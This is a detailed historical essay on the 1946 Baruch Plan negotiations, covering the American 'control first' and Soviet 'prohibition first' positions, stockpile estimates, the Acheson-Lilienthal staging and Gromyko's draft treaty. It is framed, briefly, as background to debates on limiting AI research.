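# The 1946 Baruch Plan dispute over who must disarm first, and its bearing on limits to automated AI research

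## The atomic monopoly in 1946 and the task given to the United Nations

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal to place atomic energy under international control, which then meant giving an international body powers to own, license or inspect atomic materials, plants and weapons. The financier Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, less than a year after the United States had dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. The Soviet Union answered five days later with its own proposal. A UN commission argued over international control for nearly two years, in more than 200 meetings, before reporting in May 1948 that it could make no further progress.

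The argument centred on which side had to meet its obligations first. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to open itself to an international authority before the United States gave up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed before it would consider opening anything. Goldschmidt watched the dispute at close range as scientific adviser to the French delegation. In *A forerunner of the NPT?* (the NPT is the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons), he writes that the two positions seemed irreconcilable from the start.

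The American order, "control first", requires inspection and control to be working before the holder of the bomb gives it up. Under the Soviet order, "prohibition first", governments outlaw the weapon and destroy their stocks without waiting for a working control system. "Binding the rival first" is a more general term for a demand by the leader in a technology that others accept limits or inspection before it accepts any comparable limit itself. How far the Baruch Plan was such a demand depends on how one weighs what the United States would have handed over early, above all its technical knowledge, against the bombs, which it would have given up last. But in a discussion among American officials that the State Department later published, Admiral Turner pointed out that his government had made "no definite commitment to destroy" its bombs and had only proposed to dispose of them at a late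 stage.

People now cite the case in discussions of AI because it was an early attempt to agree on limits to a powerful technology while one country led in it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the history for lessons about such agreements.

### What the United States held

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had few of them. Goldschmidt put the stock at about half a dozen in mid-1946. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) lists 2 bombs for 1945, 9 for 1946 and 13 for 1947. Goldschmidt and the department can both be right, because the department gave one figure per year without specifying the date. If the seven bombs built in 1946 were completed at an even pace, the United States would have had five or six by midsummer.

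The official count does not subtract the two bombs that a joint Army and Navy task force exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in July 1946. The department lists 9 bombs for that year, the sum of 2 from 1945 and 7 built in 1946. Perhaps it never counted test bombs. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, independently estimates 11 for 1946 in its *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*. For the summer of 1946, six to nine is a fair estimate, and it is safe to say "fewer than a dozen".

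The size of the American stockpile also depends on whether unassembled weapons count as bombs. When officials briefed President Truman in April 1947, the country had 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and few people trained to assemble them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air* (2012). A historian's note in a document that the advocacy group ICAAD keeps online gives a lower figure for about the same time, parts for probably seven bombs, none of them complete. Truman had been president for two years but had not known the size of the arsenal his government was bargaining over throughout 1946, and the news visibly shocked him. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) quotes one of those present, who remembered that he "looked grim and gray".

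Goldschmidt argued that the United States had too few bombs to keep back a significant number in secret, even had it wanted to, whereas a country with thousands could easily hide some. The argument has force, but it holds only if outsiders could see the production records. Someone in Moscow relying on newspapers could not have known whether there were nine bombs or ninety. The favourable period was also short, because the stockpile grew to 50 bombs in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to the official list.

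That growth came from the plants, which in 1946 were the larger part of the American lead. The United States owned the only industrial-scale nuclear facilities in the world. It enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and made plutonium in reactors at Hanford in Washington State. But American Diplomacy describes General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, struggling to hold on to the parts of it that produced these two materials, while technical difficulties threatened to close at least part of Hanford.

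In 1946 only a specially modified B-29 bomber could carry an atomic bomb. An official history, *The Development of Strategic Air Command, 1946-1976* (Hopkins, 1976), lists only one unit, the 509th, as able to drop one when the command began work that March. In December the command had 148 B-29s, most of them unmodified. The Aviationist's *The B-29 Goes Atomic* (2026) counts 46 modified aircraft delivered before Japan surrendered, but it is less certain how many were still usable a year later. MKSheppard's *Strategic Air Command (SAC) OBATS (1946-1990)* gives a figure of about 30. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a forum post adapted from a reference book, but it matches the 30 aircraft that Hopkins gives as the authorised strength of one bomb group. Even in perfect weather and after months of practice, the 509th missed the target ship by more than 500 yards when it dropped the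 first Bikini bomb.

The bomb still mattered politically. In November 1946, during the UN talks, six B-29s flew along the border of Soviet-occupied territory and called at several European capitals. They did not come from the 509th, but Hopkins regards the flight as the command's first use of its bombers for diplomacy, because people knew the B-29 as the aircraft that carried the atomic bomb.

### What the Soviet Union had under way

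The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946, and its first reactor did not sustain a chain reaction until 25 December. According to Goldschmidt, Soviet scientists were aiming to match the American wartime pace of less than three years from the first reactor to the first explosion, and the diplomats at the UN knew nothing of this.

Washington knew that the Soviets had a large atomic programme, though not its details. In November 1946 the American embassy in Moscow wrote of the Soviets' "own gigantic atomic research project", as quoted in the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The programme also had help from Soviet spies, who had penetrated the American project early in the war. Groves knew by 1942 that they were trying to do so. Yet he expected the Soviets to need twenty years to build a bomb.

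The military balance also depended on conventional forces. The United States was sending its soldiers home, and its air forces had shrunk by two-thirds from a wartime strength of 243 groups, while strong Soviet divisions remained in Europe. Washington saw its few bombs as the counterweight to those divisions. Moscow relied on keeping the locations of its factories and bases secret as a defence against atomic attack, so inspection was a military question for the Soviet Union regardless of what inspectors might find in a laboratory.

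### Why control meant control of uranium and plutonium

A fission bomb needs a few kilograms or tens of kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium, and producing either material is the hard part. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which will not sustain the explosion. The two are chemically almost identical, so separating them takes enormous plants that use their slight difference in weight. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and chemists then extract it from the used fuel.

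A country that has enriched uranium or plutonium can design and build a bomb in buildings that look like ordinary laboratories or workshops. Mines, reactors and separation plants are much harder to hide. Anyone who wanted to stop the spread of bombs therefore had to watch, or own, the production of uranium and plutonium.

The plants that make material for bombs can also serve peaceful purposes, which makes control difficult. A reactor that boils water to drive a turbine makes plutonium in its fuel. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can, with more work, enrich it for a bomb. A 1946 paper for the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, since published by the State Department, warned that industrial atomic energy would place any nation "within a short step" of the bomb. It advised putting the knowledge needed for atomic power in the same category as knowledge of the bomb, and held that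 no realistic system of inspection and control that would ensure against military production was yet apparent.

If that was right, then under a treaty that banned only the finished weapon, any country with an atomic power industry would have been close to having a bomb. The American planners reached much the same conclusion, so they wanted no nation to control the dangerous plants. But no power station ran on uranium in 1946, and nobody knew how large the industry would become or how soon. The United States was asking the Soviet Union to give up national control over something that might become a main source of energy for its economy.

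### From the Moscow conference to the commission

The United States, Britain and Canada, the partners in the wartime project, agreed in Washington in November 1945 on an approach to international control of atomic energy. The American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, took the idea of a UN commission to Moscow, where he met the British and Soviet foreign ministers from 16 to 26 December. The Soviets had put atomic energy last on a long agenda. To Byrnes's surprise, they accepted the American proposal with one change: the UN General Assembly would set up the commission, but the commission would report to the Security Council and answer to it "in matters affecting security".

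The change mattered a good deal to the Soviet Union. In the General Assembly every member had one vote, and most members were closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union. The Security Council had eleven members. Five of them (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) had permanent seats, and each could veto, or block, any decision that was not purely procedural. The Soviet Union had made this veto a major condition of joining the United Nations.

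The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union submitted the draft resolution to the General Assembly jointly with France, China and Canada. The Assembly passed it as its first resolution on 24 January 1946, with 47 states in favour, none against and 4 not voting, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. The resolution created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC). The Soviet delegate told the meeting, "Let this noble move achieve a fine and complete success," according to a parliamentary paper at the National Library of New Zealand.

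The commission consisted of the eleven states on the Security Council, plus Canada when it did not hold a Council seat, which made twelve members in 1946. Nine of them leaned towards the American view and only Poland sided with the Soviet Union. Soviet delegates could therefore expect to lose any vote in the commission, but they could veto any action in the Council, so neither side had much reason to give way.

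In the resolution itself, the UN General Assembly told the commission to work "with the utmost despatch" and to make specific proposals for four things:

1. the exchange of basic scientific information between all nations for peaceful ends;
2. control of atomic energy, as far as is needed to keep its use peaceful;
3. the removal from every country's arsenal of atomic bombs and of any other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction";
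4. effective safeguards, by inspection and other means, to protect states that comply against the hazards of violation and evasion.

The dispute the following summer was about the third and fourth items, the elimination of weapons and safeguards. The Assembly fixed no order between them. It said the work should proceed by "separate stages", each of which, if successful, would build the world's confidence before the next began, but it did not name the stages. These were stages of the commission's own work, which was to make proposals; it had no power to disarm or inspect anyone. A government that favoured control first could find support in the wording on stages, since working inspection is an obvious source of confidence. One that favoured prohibition first could reply that the elimination of weapons comes before safeguards on the list, or that scrapping the existing bombs would do more for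 confidence than inspection could. Forty-seven governments had been able to vote for the text partly because it left the order open.

On 7 January, before the UN vote, Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to study controls and safeguards, "anticipating favorable action" at the UN. He received its findings, the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), on 17 March. Truman asked Baruch that same day to lead the negotiations, and Baruch eventually adopted most of the committee's findings.

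## The American position: inspection and control before disarmament

American officials worked out their order of steps between November 1945 and June 1946. They changed their minds about how strictly one stage had to follow another and what should happen to a country that cheated. But in every version, the United States would keep its bombs until late in the process.

The main condition, free inspection, predated all of the plans. In October 1945 Byrnes agreed, in a conversation the State Department later published, that cooperation on atomic energy was "predicated on free inspection at all times". His example was Romania and Bulgaria, two countries under Soviet occupation whose governments Washington would not recognise because it could not find out what was going on there.

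### From Bush's three stages to the Moscow draft

On 3 November 1945, a week before the American, British and Canadian leaders met in Washington, Byrnes asked Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research office, for a policy paper. According to the Department of Energy, Bush proposed three stages. All nations would first open their research laboratories to foreign scientists. If that went well, they would exchange information on industrial uses and set up an inspection system. Finally, they would agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, with inspectors checking that no one diverted material to bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the United States would convert its own bombs to peaceful uses at the very end.

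Bush's scheme was a series of tests. A government that would not let a foreign physicist into a university laboratory was unlikely to let an inspector into a uranium plant, and the United States would discover such a refusal before it had given up much of value.

Byrnes liked the paper but asked Bush and Groves what the country would do "with our bombs in the meantime". Bush and Groves (1945) replied the next day in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*. They assumed that the United States would go on making the explosive material, but suggested that once the talks had gone far enough, it might announce that it would not assemble this material into bombs. It would store the metal in bars for future power stations and invite international inspectors to check them as soon as an inspection system existed. The only drawback they saw was that the country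 could not use the material in bombs "without a period of preparation". The proposal was tentative, but Groves, the general who had overseen the building of the bomb, signed it.

Henry Stimson had made a bolder proposal in September, just before he retired as Secretary of War. He wanted to approach Moscow directly and offer to stop all weapons work if the Soviets did the same. If the two sides then agreed to ban the bomb, the United States might impound its existing stock. The Cabinet was unenthusiastic and Truman never fully committed to it. Bush's plan went through the United Nations instead, which suited Byrnes because it delayed substantive talks with the Soviets for some time.

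In December two State Department officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, headed the committee that drafted the version Byrnes took to Moscow. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, they followed Bush but allowed work on a stage to begin before the previous stage was complete. Under a strict sequence, one unsettled complaint about access to laboratories would delay every later stage, including the one covering the bombs. Overlapping stages avoided that delay, but the United States might then be handing over knowledge while inspectors were still arguing about where they could go.

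Leading senators were already worried about stages of any kind, for much the same reason. Time's *Safety in a Package* reported that they warned Byrnes before he left for Moscow that too much information would get out before there were real safeguards. The Moscow communiqué kept the stages anyway. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator from Michigan, then got Truman to promise at the White House to release no atomic secrets until a full security system was in effect. The State Department also assured Vandenberg that it really intended the stages to be simultaneous.

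By January 1946 American officials had presented the stages as successive, as overlapping and as simultaneous. The General Assembly's resolution described the stages as strictly successive. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress by an analyst at its research service, the Soviet government had accepted that wording at Moscow mainly in exchange for the commission's link to the Security Council.

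### The consultants' report of March 1946

Acheson's committee handed the detailed work to a board of five consultants led by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The other members were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. The board wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would itself own and run the dangerous activities, from uranium mines to weapons research.

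Their first draft included almost nothing about stages beyond an opening survey of raw materials. According to Wu, Acheson's committee made them add more. Bush argued that introducing control in a single step would favor the Soviets because of their advantage in land forces. Acheson saw the early stages as a test of good faith. If a country cheated in the first stage, the second would not begin. Groves wanted the stages spelled out as fully as possible, to show where Americans would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them".

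The consultants were unhappy about this. They were realistic about the Soviet Union, but they thought it bad tactics to write distrust into an opening offer and would have preferred to work out the stages during the negotiations. They gave in because somebody else would have written the section if they had refused.

In that section the consultants separated two kinds of step. Some had to come in a fixed order for the plan to work. Control of raw materials was the clearest case, since an Authority that did not know where the uranium was could not know whether anyone was diverting it. The order of the other steps affected only whether governments would accept the plan. The consultants put the surrender of America's special position in this second group and left it to diplomats. They wrote that its timing "may be decisive for the acceptability of the international controls". By their own analysis,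 then, leaving the bombs until last was a political choice, since the plan had no technical need for it.

The consultants also divided the American monopoly into knowledge and physical things. The United States could never take back knowledge that it had disclosed, so they released it in portions. The committee's covering letter gives four points of release:

1. During the UN talks, the United States would release enough for other governments to judge whether the proposals could work.
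2. When the Authority came into being, it would get most of the remaining scientific knowledge, but not the industrial know-how.
3. When the Authority was ready to run plants, it would get the know-how.
4. Last of all, when the Authority took over research on explosives, it would learn how to build a bomb.

The committee thought the first release of information might save as much as a year for a country able to arm itself within five years, and doubted that any country other than Britain or Canada could move that fast. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years later. Much of the information was already public, and a panel of wartime scientists had recommended releasing the rest, either at once or eventually, even without international control. The United States would therefore have contributed something early on, but not much. Even that was hard to reconcile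 with what Truman had promised Vandenberg.

Physical things would move more slowly, starting with raw materials, then production plants, then explosives. The consultants wrote that the United States would eventually have to close or transfer its ore, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, its stock of uranium and plutonium, its bombs and Los Alamos. They openly acknowledged the advantage of a slow pace, which was that if the scheme collapsed at any time during the transition, the United States would "be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

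That sentence was meant to reassure Americans, but the State Department published it. Baruch later offered a copy to every member of the UN commission, so Soviet diplomats could read that the planners expected the United States to stay ahead throughout the transition.

### What Baruch promised, and when

Baruch presented the official version on 14 June. The text in Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, puts the American concessions behind a single long condition. There must be "an adequate system for control of atomic energy", including renunciation of the bomb. Governments must have agreed on this system and put it "into effective operation". They must also have set up "condign punishments", meaning fitting ones, for breaking its rules. When all that was in place, three things would follow:

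1. The manufacture of atomic bombs would stop.
2. The United States would dispose of its existing bombs under the terms of the treaty.
3. The Authority would have full information on how to produce atomic energy.

Neither a signed treaty nor the arrival of the first inspectors would meet this condition. Baruch then repeated the offer "so as to avoid misunderstanding" and tightened it by requiring the system to be "fully effective". Until it was, the United States would be free to keep its bombs and make new ones.

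Baruch himself added the punishments. The consultants had treated their plan as a warning system that would alert other countries if one seized a plant and give them time to respond. Baruch thought a warning was not enough. He also wanted to stop the five permanent members from using their Security Council vetoes to protect a violator, which started a separate dispute.

His third promise is a little odd, because the Authority would need much of the know-how for running uranium plants before the system could be in effective operation. Baruch addressed this later in the speech by saying that once the Authority existed, the United States would join other nations in giving it the information it needed, and would yield control of its own activities "to the extent required by each stage". The third promise makes sense if it refers to the last of the information, after the Authority had already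 received the rest.

The table below lists the steps in their most likely order. Baruch did not set out such a timetable himself, and most of the sequence comes from the consultants. The last column shows each item's status.

| Step | The United States | The Soviet Union and other states | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN talks, before any treaty | Discloses what others need to judge its proposals; may go on making bombs | Have no specific duty to disclose | Baruch for the disclosure; Barnard and colleagues for both |
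| Authority created | Discloses most of its remaining science, but not know-how or bomb design | Share the information the Authority needs | Baruch for the duty to share; Barnard and colleagues for the limits |
| Uranium and thorium | Opens its deposits to survey and control | Open theirs, and admit the surveyors | Both; the first job for Barnard and colleagues, an early one for Baruch |
| Production plants | Gives up control of Oak Ridge and Hanford; discloses industrial know-how | Give up control of any dangerous plants; may receive Authority plants on their soil | Both; only Barnard and colleagues place this after raw materials |
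| Research on explosives | Closes or transfers Los Alamos; discloses bomb design | Give up any research of this kind | Baruch for the Authority's sole right; Barnard and colleagues for the late date |
| Full control working, punishments set | Stops making bombs and disposes of its stock | Remain under control; have no known bombs to give up | Baruch |
| Legal ban on national bombs | Accepts a date and conditions fixed in the charter | Accept the same | A later American memorandum, which Wu quotes |

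The survey of raw materials was to cover the whole world, and Baruch called complete information about world supplies one of the Authority's "earliest purposes". Zaidi and Dafoe make the survey sound more one-sided, writing that the plan "insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step", which would have made Moscow reveal secrets while the United States gave nothing in return. The duty was the same for every country, but it would have been harder on the Soviet Union, because a search for uranium would have taken foreigners through a country that relied on secrecy for its defence.

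Zaidi and Dafoe also see a "hidden U.S. veto" in the arrangement, because the United States would give up so little in the early stages that it could walk away with minimal loss. This is fair as to the bombs and plants, which would have stayed on American soil, but it leaves out the knowledge, which the United States could not recover. The committee estimated that the first instalment of that knowledge would save a rival about a year at most, so the omission does not weaken their point much.

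### What Baruch left open

Baruch said control would have to take effect "in successive stages", and the charter should either fix those stages or provide a way to move from one to the next. He did not say how many there would be or how long each would last. The consultants had been nearly as vague. They expected the whole plan to take "a period of years", and suggested that the charter might forbid some steps until a set number of years had passed or until control of raw materials had reached a certain standard.

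He also did not say who would decide that a stage was complete. This mattered more than the number of stages, because whoever decided would also determine when the United States had to disarm. The consultants had mentioned the possibility that the Authority would certify its own control of raw materials before going on to other work. The UN commission's first report, at the end of 1946, instead recommended that the commission itself supervise the transition and determine when each stage was over. Moscow had little reason to be reassured by this, since by Zaidi and Dafoe's count ten of the commission's twelve members sided with the American plan in that December's vote.

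According to Wu, the first American memorandum to the commission after the speech added that the charter should state when, and on what conditions, national possession of atomic weapons would become illegal, but it proposed no date. A second memorandum was no more definite. When Soviet delegates asked when the United States would give up its bombs, the Americans answered that it would do so when the safeguards in operation "provided security for all participating States". A government that thought the safeguards inadequate could always say that this condition had not been met.

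Some of this has an innocent explanation. No international body had ever tried to run an industry of this kind, and nobody in 1946 could have honestly said when a worldwide uranium survey would end. The consultants also thought that the schedule should be negotiated. But the Americans could have set a specific condition instead of a date, for example by offering to stop making bombs once the Authority controlled a stated list of mines and plants. A follower could have planned around such a rule, but it could do little with a promise that depended on a system becoming "adequate".

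### The limit on national research

Baruch wanted the Authority to have the "sole and exclusive right to conduct research in the field of atomic explosives". Countries could continue other atomic research and use research reactors under licence, but no national laboratory could work on the bomb.

His reason was that the Authority had to draw the line between dangerous and harmless work, and move it as the science changed, so it needed to know more than anyone it was policing. It also had to recognise a secret bomb project, which is hard for people who have never studied how to build a bomb. Reserving an activity for the Authority would also make inspection simpler, because an inspector who found anyone else doing it would have found a violation, whatever its purpose.

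The same reasoning applied to factories. According to the copy of Baruch's speech in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin* (Evatt, 1946), a cable the Australian foreign minister sent home that day, the Authority would run every plant that made bomb material "in dangerous quantities". Baruch was less definite about mines. The consultants had expected the Authority to operate them, but he let the form of control depend on geology and economics.

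On paper, the research rule applied equally to every country, including the United States, which would have lost Los Alamos as a national weapons laboratory. In practice, it would have favored the United States, because American scientists already had a bomb and working designs when Soviet scientists would have had to stop their research without having built one.

The two countries might also not have stopped weapons research on the same day. Baruch did not say when the Authority's exclusive right to explosives research would begin. The consultants expected it to take up this research near the end of the transition, and left unclear whether national laboratories could continue until then. If they could, the Soviet Union might have kept working on the bomb for years under the plan, which Washington would hardly have tolerated. If the rule took effect at once for everyone except the existing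 American laboratory, the plan would plainly have bound the Soviet Union first. Baruch's list of punishable offences does not mention research by name. It covers possession of bombs, possession or separation of bomb material, seizure of plants, interference with the Authority, and "dangerous projects" without a licence. A weapons laboratory would presumably fall under the last of these.

### The case for control first

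If the two governments had signed a ban without inspection and the United States had scrapped its bombs, a country that later made five in secret would have been the only atomic power. A hidden bomb gives a greater advantage when other countries have fewer, so the gain from cheating on such a ban would be greatest once everyone else had complied. Baruch told the commission that governments had tried "simple renunciation" before and that it had failed.

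Taking a bomb apart also leaves its uranium or plutonium behind. The American delegate raised this in the second year of the talks, when the Soviet Union proposed an amendment that called for destroying weapons but did not cover the material inside them. Neither side wanted to destroy the material, because it had peaceful uses. But whoever held it could make it back into a bomb, so the American delegate argued that controlling it was the real issue. This is probably the best argument for establishing control first, because it applies even if every government is honest on the day it signs.

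American officials also worried about how quickly another country could build a bomb. Baruch estimated that a country starting from nothing would need several years, but might need only twelve months if it seized an Authority plant, or less if it had also prepared in secret. The United States, having destroyed its bombs, would have to start making them again while the other side was already at work. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not "throw away our gun until we are sure" that nobody else could arm against it. The danger was real but overstated, because a country that has already built bombs keeps its designs and trained people, and would be likely to win a race against a newcomer.

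Bush's point about the Soviet armies was different because atomic inspection could not have addressed it. Even a complete count of Soviet uranium would have left the Soviet divisions in Europe. If the bomb was there to balance those divisions, the United States had a reason to keep it even after control was working perfectly. Baruch came close to saying this when he told the commission that before a country gives up "any winning weapons", it needs a guarantee against other weapons as well, and perhaps "against war itself". He did not make this a formal condition of the three promises, but a suspicious listener could have taken it for one.

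A treaty also needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Baruch said openly that his offer was subject to "our constitutional processes". The Department of Energy cites polls from September 1945 in which about 70 per cent of the public, and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned, objected to sharing atomic secrets with other nations. The pollsters asked about sharing secrets rather than giving up bombs, and did so within weeks of the end of the war, but people who opposed sharing information were unlikely to approve of scrapping the weapon first. Baruch briefed the Senate's atomic energy committee two days before his speech, and its members seemed to welcome his plan but were unlikely to have welcomed the Soviet one.

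Putting control first also required more of the United States than critics sometimes allow. American officials did not think they could keep their lead. One paper that the State Department later published said the lead "will wane with the passage of time", and the consultants expected the position to change profoundly within five to twenty years. American officials were offering to speed this up. They even wanted the Authority to build dangerous plants in other countries, with no more than a token guard, so that no nation would gain much by seizing the ones on its own soil. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have an atomic industry, could have ended up with one on its territory. Under the Soviet sequence, which put disarmament first, only the United States had anything to destroy. Baruch asked in October 1946 why America alone should "be asked to make sacrifices".

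### Bomb production during the transition

The hardest objection to answer was that Baruch's condition let the United States keep making bombs throughout the transition, and nobody knew how long that would last. A country that opened its mines to inspectors in the first year might face a larger American arsenal in the third. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, was among those who attacked the American terms that summer.

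Acheson's committee noted in its letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority started work, only "at some stage". It made no recommendation for or against an early stop, which it regarded as a decision for the government "in the light of all the facts of the world situation". This position was defensible up to a point, because if the United States had stopped production during the talks and the talks had failed, it would have lost time and got nothing in return.

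The order of transfers gives a better answer. The consultants wanted the Authority to take over production plants before it took over explosives. Once the Authority controlled Oak Ridge and Hanford, the United States would have had no new uranium-235 or plutonium of its own and could have made more bombs only from its existing stock. In practice, the arsenal would have stopped growing well before the last stage. But Baruch listed the end of manufacture among the steps that would follow once the whole system was working, and a Soviet reader had no reason to infer a more generous timetable.

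The United States could also have promised to leave its new material unassembled, as Bush and Groves had suggested seven months earlier, but Baruch did not include this in his speech. The promise would not have weakened the country much, since by April 1947 none of its bombs were assembled. It would not have satisfied a government that wanted the bombs destroyed, and there were not yet any inspectors to verify it. But it would have given the follower something at the start, and Groves himself was prepared to consider it.

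## The Soviet position: prohibition before inspection

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative at the United Nations, answered Baruch on 19 June 1946 with two proposals. One was a treaty banning atomic weapons, which he wanted governments to sign immediately. The other was a plan for the commission's work, including its work on control. People who summarise the Soviet position often leave out the plan, which makes Moscow sound more hostile to control than it was.

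### The treaty and the two committees

Gromyko (1946), in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, needed only three pages for the treaty. Each government that joined would have four duties:

1. never to use atomic weapons;
2. not to produce or store them;
3. to destroy all its stocks within three months of the treaty's entry into force;
4. to pass laws within six months that punished violations severely.

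The Soviet proposal required states to destroy unfinished weapons as well as finished ones, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of Gromyko's speech, adds that any country could sign, including those outside the United Nations. There were no inspectors, and each state would enforce the ban under its own criminal law. Under the proposal's timetable, the United States would have finished destroying its bombs three months before any country needed a domestic law against building new ones.

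Ferdinand Eberstadt, who spoke for the United States in the subcommittee that took up the plans in July, said many Americans saw the treaty as "virtually unilateral" disarmament. The minutes are in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946).

Eberstadt also noticed that the treaty did not mention research. Baruch wanted an international body to have the sole right to work on atomic explosives, whereas Gromyko would have left every national laboratory open. Under his treaty, a country could also have kept running the reactors and separation plants that make bomb material, so long as it built no weapon. This suited the Soviet Union, which was still learning to build a bomb. Its scientists could have worked almost up to the point of assembly while the United States scrapped its bombs. American scientists, who were well ahead, could also have continued their work.

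In *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission*, Gromyko (1946) wanted the commission to have two committees, one for the exchange of scientific information and the other for safeguards against harmful uses of atomic energy. He argued that governments should organise the exchange properly because many countries would acquire the knowledge anyway.

The Americans saw the information committee as another concession they would have to make. Evatt, who chaired the subcommittee, understood the Soviets to be asking the United States to stop making bombs, destroy the ones it had and tell everyone else how to make them, in return for "a mere promise" not to use them. He called the American plan a gift that nobody should refuse. Gromyko replied that a better gift would be to outlaw the bomb and destroy it.

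### When control would come

Gromyko and his colleagues discussed control all summer. The usual summary, that Moscow would not discuss control until the bombs were gone, is therefore wrong about the talks.

On 5 July Gromyko asked Eberstadt how inspection would work, how it would fit with states' sovereign rights, where the international plants would go and who would run them. Three days later he objected that the Soviet proposals were a full alternative to the American ones and went beyond a treaty. He wanted the commission to continue as a permanent body and send recommendations to the Security Council. At the end of July the French delegate, Alexandre Parodi, suggested asking the commission's scientists whether effective control was possible. Gromyko remarked that nobody questioned the need for some kind of control, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946).

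The scientists reported in September that they had found no technical reason to think effective control impossible. The Soviet member voted for the report, with the reservation that most of its conclusions were hypothetical because the information was so limited. His reservation was fair, since the scientists had acknowledged in the report that their information was incomplete. On 8 October the Soviet Union joined a unanimous vote to study the safeguards needed at each stage of producing and using atomic energy. By then the United States had exploded two bombs at Bikini but had disposed of no others.

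Gromyko refused to make the ban wait for control. Evatt set out the disagreement in a report to the other delegations on 12 July. Everyone on the subcommittee accepted in principle an agreement not to make or use atomic weapons. Gromyko wanted governments to conclude it immediately, before they had a general plan for control, while the majority wanted the ban to be part of the treaty that set up the control system.

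The argument about order had therefore become an argument about whether to have one treaty or two. With two, the ban could take effect within months while the commission went on working out control, whereas a single treaty would delay the ban until governments had settled everything else, including who would own the uranium. The difference between the two plans may have looked small at the time. In *Soviet's Proposal*, the Otago Daily Times (1946) wrote in late July that the American delegation reportedly saw no difference of principle between them and thought a ban might well be the first thing the commission agreed on.

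Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would almost certainly have had to destroy its atomic bombs before inspection began. He gave it three months to do so, whereas Baruch had avoided setting a date for American disarmament. Nobody could have organised inspection of the world's uranium in that time. Gromyko also set no deadline for international control, which left open when the Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors.

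### The case for prohibition first

A side without the bomb negotiates under pressure when the other side has it, even if nobody makes a threat. The Bikini explosions took place in the same month as the subcommittee's meetings. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a physicist on the French delegation, suggested that the United States at least stop making bombs during the negotiations, to calm public opinion and help the talks. Eberstadt refused. He thought a halt should result from the talks, and he was also thinking of American opinion.

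His refusal is understandable, since a halt would have given away one of the few concessions the United States had to offer. But it meant that the American stockpile could grow every month the Soviet Union held out. At the end of July, Gromyko complained that no country had the right to tell others to accept its plan or go without a ban.

The incentives to finish the control system strengthen the Soviet argument. Under the American sequence, the United States had little to lose from delay because it would keep its bombs until the controls were in place. If it had given them up first, it would have been as exposed to cheating as everyone else and would have had a strong reason to get inspectors working quickly. A ban would have put the two sides in roughly the same position, and they could then have bargained over control as equals.

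Prohibition before inspection works only if the follower still wants control after the leader has disarmed. The Soviet Union relied on secrecy for its defence, and once the American bombs were gone it would have had most of what it wanted. It could then have let talks about inspectors go on for years. The United States would have had no bombs left to bargain with, though it could have threatened to start building them again.

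The Soviet objection to disclosure is harder to answer. Once surveyors had mapped its uranium deposits and visited its factories, the Soviet Union could not take back what they had learned. If the treaty then collapsed, the United States, its most likely enemy, would have a list of Soviet targets and would still have its bombs. American officials feared losing their own technical secrets in the same way, so they had no good reason to dismiss the Soviet fear.

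In return, the Soviet Union would have received a promise with few details. When Gromyko asked how the world would get from its present situation to the one in the American plan, Eberstadt told him that it would happen in stages, but admitted that his memorandum only raised the question without answering it. He also had no fixed view on whether citizens of the host country could staff plants that the Authority did not own. It was only the third meeting, but these details mattered to a government deciding whether to let an international body run plants on its territory.

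Moscow was selective about disclosure, though. Like the Americans, it was readiest to ask for information that it could give at little disadvantage to itself. The UN General Assembly's *Forty-second Plenary Meeting* (1946) records the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, complaining that Britain and the United States had opposed a request for information about troops and bases abroad. The Soviet Union had asked every UN member to report the forces it kept in other countries, except in former enemy territory, which would have exempted the Soviet armies in Germany and Romania.

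Governments friendly to Washington would also probably have decided when the United States had to disarm, and Baruch wanted no veto over the Authority's work. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), though sympathetic to Moscow, makes the same point about the majority, and the count of votes in 1946 supports it.

Molotov thought he already had an example of how such a majority would behave. Soviet troops had stayed in Iran, and the Security Council had taken up the matter. After the troops left, the Soviet and Iranian governments both asked the Council to drop it, but the Council kept it on the agenda. Molotov called this attitude "frankly ill-disposed". This is Molotov's account, but it helps explain why his government would not trust an international majority to decide when the United States had to keep its promise.

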